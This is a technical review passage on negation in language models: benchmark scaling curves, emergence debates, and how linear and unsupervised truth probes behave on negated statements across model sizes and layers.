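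NeQA answers are single letters, so the cut-off effect described earlier applies instead. The Brier score has no such cut-off. For two options, it is the squared gap between the right option's probability and 1, so if that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the score falls only from about 0.30 to 0.20. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore Google's LaMDA models on tasks where the models had shown sudden gains, the jumps disappeared.

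Zhang and colleagues used accuracy for both parts of NeQA, so this objection applies to their S-curve, and the recovery may be less sharp than the scoring makes it look. The objection doesn't explain the fall below chance. If larger models had given the right option a higher probability on every question, accuracy could not have gone down. It fell from 54% in the smallest GPT-3 model to 33% in the largest, so the larger models must have given the wrong answer a higher probability on many questions.

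Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real jumps are impossible, and later work has found some that remain under continuous measures. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found the jump mentioned earlier, at a certain level of prediction error, on two large exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. A small model trained for longer may also reach that level, so the result does not tie the threshold to a particular model size.

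*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The statistic divides the total gain by a typical step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent by Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion, although most people would call the last step a jump.

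Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, come closest to testing negation with a continuous score. They ran 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions by how badly the smaller models had done. On the hardest questions for several benchmarks, a version of the Brier score worsened with compute, then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, worsened and improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled, so overall performance stayed flat until both groups began to improve together. A benchmark can also show a sudden gain in this way, without any single ability appearing suddenly.

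One of Wu and Lo's hard questions asks models to complete "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² operations gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without "doesn't", and 0.18 to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy". Wu and Lo conclude that small models overlook the negation. The example is less clear evidence of this than it seems, because "cold to hot ever" also got 0.29, and deleting "doesn't" would not make that option correct. Sorting questions by the mistakes of small models may also exaggerate the later recovery, since small models will have done badly on some of the hardest questions partly by chance.

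Chance can also determine which model appears to cross a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the parameters' starting values. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, even under a continuous measure of error. A jump in accuracy between two model sizes could therefore occur because one training run happened to land in the better cluster. Developers usually train a large model only once, so it is hard to rule out chance for GPT-3 or PaLM.

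Sudden gains are therefore possible in general, but the evidence for one in negation is still weak. NeQA's S-curve is based on accuracy scores from four to six models. A convincing test would involve training several models at each of many sizes within one family and plotting the probability they assign to the right option.

### What moves the turning point

Even if the S-curve is real, the scale at which it rises depends heavily on the prompt. The next table shows the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for the four original GPT-3 models on NeQA.

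| Prompt | ada (smallest) | babbage | curie | davinci (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54 | 54 | 36 | 33 |
| Hint | 55 | 47 | 35 | 51 |
| Solved examples | 51 | 55 | 51 | 22 |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 53 | 65 |

Across the same four models, accuracy falls, follows a U-shape or rises with model size, depending on what precedes the question. Small changes to the prompt's wording did not change the shape, but adding information did. Solved examples without reasoning made the largest model worse, and in the Text Series they lowered davinci's accuracy to 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn the answer format from such examples better than they learn the reversal. In the formula, this would raise q and leave n low, which lowers the score. McKenzie and colleagues also found that solved examples hurt the larger Anthropic models on this task.

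Reasoning helps most, but not in every model family. In the Text Series, it raised davinci's accuracy from 31% to 89% and davinci-v2's from 56% to 98%. AI21 Labs' Jurassic models scored 49%, 53% and 51% with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues label this a rising trend, but the models could easily be guessing.

The gain from reasoning also makes accuracy harder to interpret as evidence about world models. A model that writes out its reasoning can first state that a beagle is a dog and then pick the other option in a later step, so it never has to combine the fact and the negation in a single pass through its layers. A correct answer reached this way shows that the model can carry out the reversal in text, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model's activations already represented the negated statement as true or false.

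Training data moves the turning point too. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is bad". They varied the proportion of negated sentences. After one pass through the data, larger models did worse on negated sentences when these made up 0.01% of the total. At 0.1% the curve was U-shaped, and at 1% larger models did better throughout. After three passes, the curve at 0.01% was U-shaped as well. They argue that because training reduces the average error, a model learns the common affirmative pattern first and improves on the rare negated one only after most other errors have gone.

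Post-training matters at least as much as size. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) measured how often models in the GPT-neo family completed a negated prompt with an answer that the negation ruled out. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* summarises the same study and reports that performance across its benchmarks stayed flat or fell with size, and that only instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches models to follow instructions, improved this pattern. Instruction tuning does not help on every task, though. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, instruction-following models did worse than others when asked to repeat text containing mistakes.

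Although scale clearly helps, the model size at which the turning point occurs therefore varies too much across prompts and model families to be an accuracy threshold. PaLM with 62 billion parameters is below the supposed threshold when it answers immediately and above it when it reasons first. In GPT-2, a hundredfold change in the proportion of negated sentences removed the dip.

### Newer tests and the kinds of negation that lag

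Chang and Bergen describe an early experiment by Jang, Ye and Seo in which larger models did worse when the instruction contained a negation, as in "Please produce a possible incorrect answer to the question". *This is not a Dataset* (2023) tested models on about 400,000 sentences. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence*, the models relied on superficial cues, and further training on such sentences helped but did not solve the problem.

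More recent models improve with size on simple negation. In *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models a short passage to treat as fact and asked whether a statement followed from it. Each statement had an affirmative and a negated version, exactly one of which followed. They made the negated versions with a rule-based program and corrected them by hand. There are 2,600 pairs based on Wikipedia claims and 6,261 based on photo captions, all translated into Czech, German and Ukrainian. The table shows the percentage of English pairs on which each model gave opposite verdicts, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

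| Model family and parameters | Wikipedia claims | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion) | 74, 89, 95 | 81, 87, 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 72 billion) | 65, 90, 93 | 62, 77, 81 |
| Mistral (12, 22 and 123 billion) | 88, 91, 91 | 87, 67, 81 |

A model can give opposite verdicts and get both wrong, but all nine models were also more accurate than guessing. Vrabcová and colleagues conclude that larger models handle negation better, contrary to the GPT-neo results, and suggest that the choice of models and their fine-tuning may explain the difference. The test design probably matters too, because the passage supplies the relevant fact and so gives the model less reason to rely on common associations. Larger models were not always better on the photo captions, where the middle Mistral model did much worse than the smallest. The models did worst in Czech, although most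 differences between pairs of languages were not statistically significant.

Negation becomes harder when the model has to work out how much of the sentence "not" applies to. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests this by giving models a sentence and asking them to find its negation among four options. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the correct negation is that he failed to do at least one of these things. One wrong option negates only part of the sentence, such as "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". The other two are a contradiction without any negation word and a paraphrase of the original. A model that only looks for "not" cannot tell the correct negation from the partial one.

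Accuracy on the 1,261 test questions generally rose with size, but moderately sized models made many mistakes. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 46 to 54% wrong, depending on the prompt and format; random guessing would get 75% wrong. In more than 70% of these errors, it chose the partial negation. It made this mistake on roughly half of the sentences that joined two main clauses, and on about a quarter to a third of those with a relative clause, such as "The man who owns the car is my neighbor". Training on 3,772 example pairs reduced the errors, but partial negation remained the main source. Instruction tuning usually helped too, though some Qwen3 base models did as well as their tuned versions or better. So and colleagues found that people also differ in how easily they make the distinction.

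The form of the negation matters even when its logical effect does not change. On NeQA, Zhang and colleagues found no clear fall in accuracy with model size for prefixes like "un-" or for "cannot", and suspect this is because these forms replace a word instead of adding one. In July 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Competence* reported a gap of up to 64 percentage points between prefixes and "not", for questions such as "Is it incorrect that …?" and "Is it not correct that …?" Part of that gap may come from English usage, since people often use "Is it not correct that …?" to invite agreement.

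That benchmark also shows that a model could get a respectable average accuracy on many yes-or-no tests of negation by always giving the same answer. It has 14,320 prompts, such as whether "Savir might be at the party" follows from "Savir is probably going to be at the party". The paper calculates each model's accuracy separately on questions where the answer is yes and questions where it is no, and takes the lower of the two, so a model that always says yes scores 0. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance. Most of the others tended to give the same answer whatever the question, even when it contained no negation.

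The same habit could affect an audit of prohibitions by Elkins and Chun (2026), which *Benchmarking LLM Competence* also describes. Open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation and 100% of the time when it used a compound one. A model that ignored "not" would produce results like these, but so would a model that endorsed whatever anyone proposed. Separating the two requires comparing these rates with how often the same models endorse the same actions when the prompt permits them. Either fault is serious for anyone relying on a model to respect a prohibition.

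Yoon and colleagues measured n more directly by counting only questions whose original version the model had answered correctly. The share of answers that changed when the question was negated rose from 39% to 47% to 63% across Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. This looks more like gradual improvement than a jump, though three models are too few to rule out a jump.

There is less evidence on the reasoning models of 2026. PaLM's results suggest that written reasoning should remove most errors on questions like NeQA's, where the model only has to recall a fact and choose the other option. But written reasoning does not seem to remove a preference for answering yes or no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* tested 29 models, most of them open-weight, and reports that extreme preferences for one answer persist in current reasoning models as well as in instruction-tuned ones.

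## Why truth probes fail on negated statements

Researchers can avoid some of the complications of prompts and answering habits by examining a model's activations while it processes a statement, before it answers. Early truth probes did well on affirmative statements but often did worse than chance on negated ones, so they may have detected association rather than truth.

### How to build a truth probe

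The researcher starts with statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and records the model's activations at one layer as it reads each statement. These are usually taken at the last token, where they can reflect the whole statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer where the true and false statements are farthest apart on average, relative to the variation within each group.

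An experiment by Marks and Tegmark supports probing activations at the end of the statement. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The answer moved towards "TRUE" only when they replaced activations at the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop, or the very end of the prompt.

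The simplest probes look for a direction. Let h be the activations for one statement and μ their average over the training statements. A logistic probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · (h − μ) measures how far the activations lie along the direction w, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A difference-of-means probe takes its direction straight from the averages:

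θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(true) = σ(θ · (h − μ)),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false training statements.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. If another feature overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference, while the difference of means can stay on the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods were about equally accurate in larger models, but that shifting activations along their directions had very different effects. With directions fitted on statements about cities, shifting along the difference-of-means direction moved LLaMA-2-13B's answers about false Spanish translations 77% of the way to its answers about true ones. Shifting along the logistic regression direction moved them 13% of the way.

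A probe might also find a pattern that the model never learned. To check this, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random parameters and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. AUROC on new statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes on the trained model were detecting something it had learned in training. But models also learn associations in training, so researchers also need to test probes on statements where truth and association disagree.

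### Azaria and Mitchell's probe on negated statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a truth probe would work on topics it had not seen. Their probe was a small neural network instead of a single direction. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), it had hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, companies and scientific facts, and trained the probe on five topics before testing it on the sixth. It was often right, but few of the statements contained a negation, so a probe that measured association instead of truth could have done well too.

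Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for LLaMA-30B (33 billion parameters) and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true. The table shows the percentage of statements the probes classified correctly at three late layers. The rows marked "extra training" are for probes also trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic.

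| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Scientific facts, negated | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Scientific facts, negated, extra training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Companies, negated | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Companies, negated, extra training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

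A probe that ignored "not" would fall from 82% on affirmative facts to about 18% on negated ones. The actual result of 37% lies between that and the 50% expected from guessing, so "not" must have changed the probe's output on some statements. That change may have had nothing to do with truth. If "not" moves all the activations in the same direction, most negated statements can end up on one side of the probe's cut-off, which pulls accuracy towards 50% however well the probe ranks them. AUROC would have been more informative here because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

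Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably found a feature that coincides with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. They compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. The features they suggest include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". A probe that detected the first would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. Scores well below half therefore suggest that the probes detect something more like association.

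Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the model instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in eight Llama models. The results depended more on the model than on the kind of probe, and in the most capable model all four kinds worked on all six topics. They argue that a simple probe is enough when the model represents truth consistently. But their standard for success was lenient, because it required only an AUROC above 0.5.

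### Contrast-Consistent Search

A probe trained on human labels may also reproduce what people believe, since people can label only statements whose truth they know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace labels with negation as the training signal. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

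The method starts with pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", or a plain statement s and its negation not-s. It records the model's activations for both and subtracts each group's average, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not themselves separate the groups. It then trains a probe p to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p(s) − (1 − p(not-s))]² + min(p(s), p(not-s))².

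The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe assign 0.5 to every statement. The second term prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.9 has a loss of 1.45.

The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues try both labellings and keep the more accurate one, so accuracy cannot fall below 50%. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers for the model to imitate. In UnifiedQA, such prompts lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while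 CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was least accurate on RoBERTa and GPT-J, at about 62% on both. GPT-J was the only model in the study with the one-directional design that most current language models use.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA-30B with pairs of plain affirmative and negated statements. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect "not" and gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each group was true.

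Subtracting the averages would largely have prevented this with a linear probe, because the two groups then have the same average position along any direction. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can pick up other differences between the groups. The more flexible probe may therefore have contributed to the failure, although Levinstein and Herrmann report trying a variety of methods without better accuracy. Marks and Tegmark had more success with linear CCS probes, which, on simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, did about as well as probes trained with labels.

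### What else satisfies the CCS loss

The loss rules out a probe that measures only association, because such a probe would give both "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" a probability near 1, and the loss would be close to its maximum. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the underlying question. For example, a probe could give 1 to the affirmative version and 0 to the negated version of every question that mentions an animal, and do the opposite for all other questions. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero, even though the probe's outputs would reveal only whether the question mentions an animal.

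The simplest case is a probe that detects "not", giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that combinations of truth with another property, such as "true and commonly believed", also satisfy the loss. A statement either has such a combined property or lacks it, so the two probabilities add up to 1, as they do for truth.

The proof shows only that such probes exist. To find out whether training produces them, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. CCS had previously identified whether the reviews were positive or negative, but its accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic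 version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

Simpler methods made the same mistakes. One finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, without requiring probabilities to add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that it is 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. CCS's main idea, requiring opposite verdicts for a statement and its negation, may therefore contribute little. It matters more which feature is most prominent in the activations once the averages are removed, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this feature need not be the model's knowledge.

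### Two directions in place of one

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler propose that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones because models represent truth along two directions, a general one that works for both affirmative and negated statements and another that depends on the statement's polarity. They found both directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

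They describe the activations for a statement as

h = m + τ t_G + τ k t_P.

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and k is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector m is the average for statements on the same topic with the same polarity, t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-dependent truth direction.

Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths a and b. After we subtract m, the four robin statements lie at these positions.

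| Statement | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird (true) | a | b |
| A robin is a tree (false) | −a | −b |
| A robin is not a tree (true) | a | −b |
| A robin is not a bird (false) | −a | b |

The last column is positive for both "bird" statements and negative for both "tree" statements, as a measure of association would be. Marks and Tegmark had similarly proposed one feature for truth and another for "close association". However, t_P could also represent a judgment of whether the statement is true once any "not" is removed, which would be knowledge about robins and not just about which words go together. Simple statements like these cannot distinguish these two explanations, because "robin" and "bird" are closely associated and robins are also birds.

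A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two rows takes the direction from (−a, −b) to (a, b). Ignoring a factor of two, that is (a, b). To score a statement, we multiply its position by this direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results:

- "A robin is a bird" scores a × a + b × b = a² + b².
- "A robin is not a tree" scores a × a − b × b = a² − b².

The probe therefore always accepts the true affirmative statement, but accepts the true negated one only if a is greater than b. The next table shows a series of imaginary models in which a rises and b falls in equal steps. The last two columns show the AUROC on negated statements if activations are normally distributed around the positions above, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3 in every direction.

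| a | b | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | AUROC, scatter 0.1 | AUROC, scatter 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With little scatter, AUROC goes from 0 to 1 in two steps, although a and b change by the same amounts throughout. All six models have a truth direction, and only the relative strength of the directions changes, but someone who saw only the AUROC column might conclude that the fourth model had suddenly acquired one. A sudden reversal in a probe's classifications is therefore weak evidence for a representation threshold. A sudden rise in benchmark accuracy can similarly come from a cut-off in the scoring. Measuring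 a and b separately would be a better test for a representation threshold.

Some real models are close to the tipping point, where a equals b. In one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axis separating true from false statements about cities was nearly at right angles to the axis for the negated versions. In the geometry above, these axes are (a, b) and (a, −b), which are at right angles only when a equals b. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the two directions each accounted for about a third of the variation related to truth in Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed. Near the tipping point, a small difference between models or layers can decide whether a probe trained on affirmative statements succeeds on negated ones.

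This also helps settle the disagreement about whether the probe or the model causes the failures. The model determines how strong each direction is, but the researcher's choice of training statements determines how much of each ends up in the probe.

### Training on both polarities

If half the training statements are negated, the average true statement lies halfway between (a, b) and (a, −b), at (a, 0), and the average false one lies at (−a, 0). The polarity-dependent part cancels, so the probe follows only the general truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training set improved their probes, mostly on negated statements about Spanish words, so the improvement carried over to a new topic.

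The cancellation depends on the proportions. If a share r of the training statements is negated, the difference of means points along (a, (1 − 2r)b), and a true negated statement scores

a² − (1 − 2r)b².

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, this is positive only if negated statements make up more than about 47% of the training set. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on scientific facts, the training data included 550 negated statements, alongside roughly 16,000 affirmative ones from the original datasets. That is about 3%, which may partly explain why accuracy rose only to 53–60%. However, their probe was a neural network, which could in principle have learned to treat negated statements separately. Logistic regression may also need fewer negated examples than a difference of means, because it adjusts its direction to reduce errors on them.

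A balanced training set can make a probe work even when the model's general truth direction is weak. In the first model in the table, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the polarity-dependent direction accounts for 16 times as much variation as the general one. Assuming the smaller scatter, a probe trained on affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0.00 on negated ones. Balanced training raises this to 0.92 without changing the model's activations, in which association may still be the most prominent feature. An AUROC of 0.92 shows that information about truth is available, but doesn't measure how strong it is relative to other features.

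High probe scores in current models have the same limitation. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger and colleagues' general direction in Qwen3-32B, using four equally large sets of statements: cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. The direction perfectly separated true from false statements within both the affirmative and the negated groups. We can learn little from these results about the strength of t_P, because the fitting procedure was designed to remove its influence. Fitting a second probe on affirmative statements alone and testing it on negated ones would show whether t_P or the general direction is stronger.

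A probe with a very high AUROC can still make many errors. When *Social Priors* applied the same direction to 200 new statements in 15 models, AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the cut-off was set so that only 1% of false statements were classified as true, the probe identified just half of the true ones in the median model.

A direction that classifies statements well is also not necessarily the one the model uses. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of ordinary text, without truth labels. These probes did worse than chance on some test sets, especially those where likely statements tended to be false. Yet shifting LLaMA-2-13B's activations along the difference-of-means direction from this training moved its answers about false Spanish translations 70% of the way to its answers about true ones. The direction fitted on cities moved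 them only slightly further. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, which may explain the effect, but Marks and Tegmark call it an open question.

Balancing polarity also removes only one of the features that can be confused with truth. The resulting direction is known to generalize only across the kinds of statement researchers have tried, so experiments restricted to English would not reveal whether it reversed in French. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on examples where truth conflicts with another feature. In one test, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The other two tests set truth against how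 likely the answer is and against what a role-played character believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including examples where the answer conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three tests.

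## How the representation of truth changes with model size and depth

If models represent truth only above a certain size, a probe trained on affirmative statements should fail on negated statements in small models but work on them in large models. Researchers have found roughly this pattern, but the same change also happens between the early and middle layers of a single model, which makes comparisons between sizes harder to interpret.

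### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained all three on about 2 trillion tokens, so differences between them should come mainly from size. Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis to plot each model's activations along the two directions in which they vary most. True and false statements separate in such a plot only if truth is among the most prominent features, so a model whose plot shows no separation may still represent truth.

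The clearest difference between model sizes appeared in statements comparing numbers, rather than in negated statements. "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", for example, becomes false if "smaller" replaces "larger". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the activations for such statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70-billion model, they separated along the same direction for both words.

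The pattern in the 13-billion-parameter model could come from a feature that records whether the first number is bigger, since a bigger first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. Such a feature would reflect a correct judgment about the numbers rather than which words go together. The comparison therefore supports the idea that larger models represent truth more abstractly, but it provides little evidence about whether mid-sized models confuse truth with association.

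In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. By layer 12 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers compute something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, and that later layers compute a more general concept that fits both kinds of statement. They propose a similar progression as models grow, but for cities they show the full sequence only across layers, not across model sizes.

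The two-direction geometry from the previous section describes this sequence well. With a and b again as the lengths of the general and polarity-dependent directions, the angle θ between the affirmative and negated axes satisfies

cos θ = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

The cosine is close to −1 when the polarity-dependent direction is much stronger than the general direction, 0 when the two are equally strong, and close to 1 when the general direction is much stronger. A gradual change in their relative strength can therefore move the axes from opposed to perpendicular to aligned, with a general truth direction present throughout.

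### Whether the directions affect answers

In the interventions mentioned earlier, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations and measured how far the answers moved. They did this only for the two larger models. The table shows the results for difference-of-means directions. A score of 100 means the model accepted false Spanish translations as confidently as true ones, or rejected true ones as confidently as false ones.

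| Statements used to find the direction | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 77 | 90 | 58 | 89 |
| Cities and their negations | 85 | 97 | 81 | 95 |
| "Larger than" | 71 | 79 | 67 | 101 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 26 | 53 | 66 | 103 |

Adding negated statements about cities made the shift more effective in both models. Balanced training removes the polarity-dependent part of the direction, so the resulting shift is shorter. It still moved the answers further, which suggests that the models' answers depended mainly on the general direction.

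Adding "smaller than" statements had the opposite effect in the 13-billion model, which surprised Marks and Tegmark because it made the probe more accurate on the same Spanish statements. The geometry may explain this. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of number statement, so averaging them cancels most of the difference and leaves a short shift. A probe's ranking of statements depends on its direction, not its length, so the probe can become more accurate while the shift becomes weaker. In the 70-billion model, the two kinds share a direction, so little cancels and the effect hardly changes.

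These experiments are good evidence that both models use something like a truth direction when they judge statements. They don't show that such a direction appears at a certain size, because they leave out the 7-billion-parameter model. The test statements were also all affirmative, so the results don't show whether shifting activations along that direction would correct a model's judgment of a negated statement.

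### Negated statements in eight models

Bao and colleagues ran a more direct test, applying probes trained on affirmative statements to negated ones. The six topics were animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish translations. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes had an AUROC above 0.5.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
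| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. The trend is clear, but the table's counts make it look sharper than it is. In the simplified geometry, they include every topic on which the general direction was stronger, even if only slightly. An improvement from 0.45 to 0.55 therefore counts as much as one from 0.05 to 0.99, while one from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't count. A model that scored zero may still have had a general truth direction on every topic.

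The results for each model also come from only one layer, the one that best separated true from false statements. This was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the 70-billion-parameter ones. In Llama-2-7B, the separation peaked clearly only for the Spanish translations, so for the other topics there was little reason to choose layer 12 over any other. If the axes in that model line up only in later layers, as they do in Llama-2-13B, a probe at layer 12 would miss the alignment.

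### The same change within one model

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false ones above true ones (AUROC close to 0). In the middle layers, probes trained in the same way ranked negated statements correctly.

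The strengths of the two directions changed over the same layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction was stronger. Substituting these shares for a² and b² in the formula gives a cosine of −0.58 (about 125 degrees) at layer 7 and 0 (90 degrees) at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a general property of how models represent truth.

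This affects how we should read the count of four topics for Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from layer 12 of the base version. In the instruction-tuned version, the two directions are equally strong at that layer, so small differences between topics could decide the result there. The base model might well have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

Depth doesn't explain all the differences, however. Llama-2-7B also has 32 layers, and Bao and colleagues tested it at the same layer as Llama-3.1-8B, so something other than the number of processing steps must account for the difference between zero topics and four. Llama-2-7B may go through the same change a few layers later, or it may never complete it. Finding out which would require testing every layer of both models on the same statements.

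### What smaller models represent

Poulis and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B. In all three, probes transferred well between simple statements about cities, their negations, and statements that joined two such facts with "and". Even a 2-billion-parameter model can therefore have a truth direction that works for negated statements, at least for the locations of cities, so any size threshold for this ability would be below the size of these models.

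*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a mixed result for an even smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction found from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. A general direction found from both kinds had an AUROC of 0.95 on the same negated statements. The angle between the affirmative and negated axes was about 115 degrees (cosine −0.415). If the two axes are equally long, the formula makes the polarity-dependent direction about 1.6 times as long as the general one.

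The polarity-dependent direction was also the more prominent one. Vicidomini took pairs of true and false statements of both polarities and found the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most, without using information about which statements contained a negation. That direction nearly matched the polarity-dependent one (cosine 0.96) and was nearly perpendicular to the general one.

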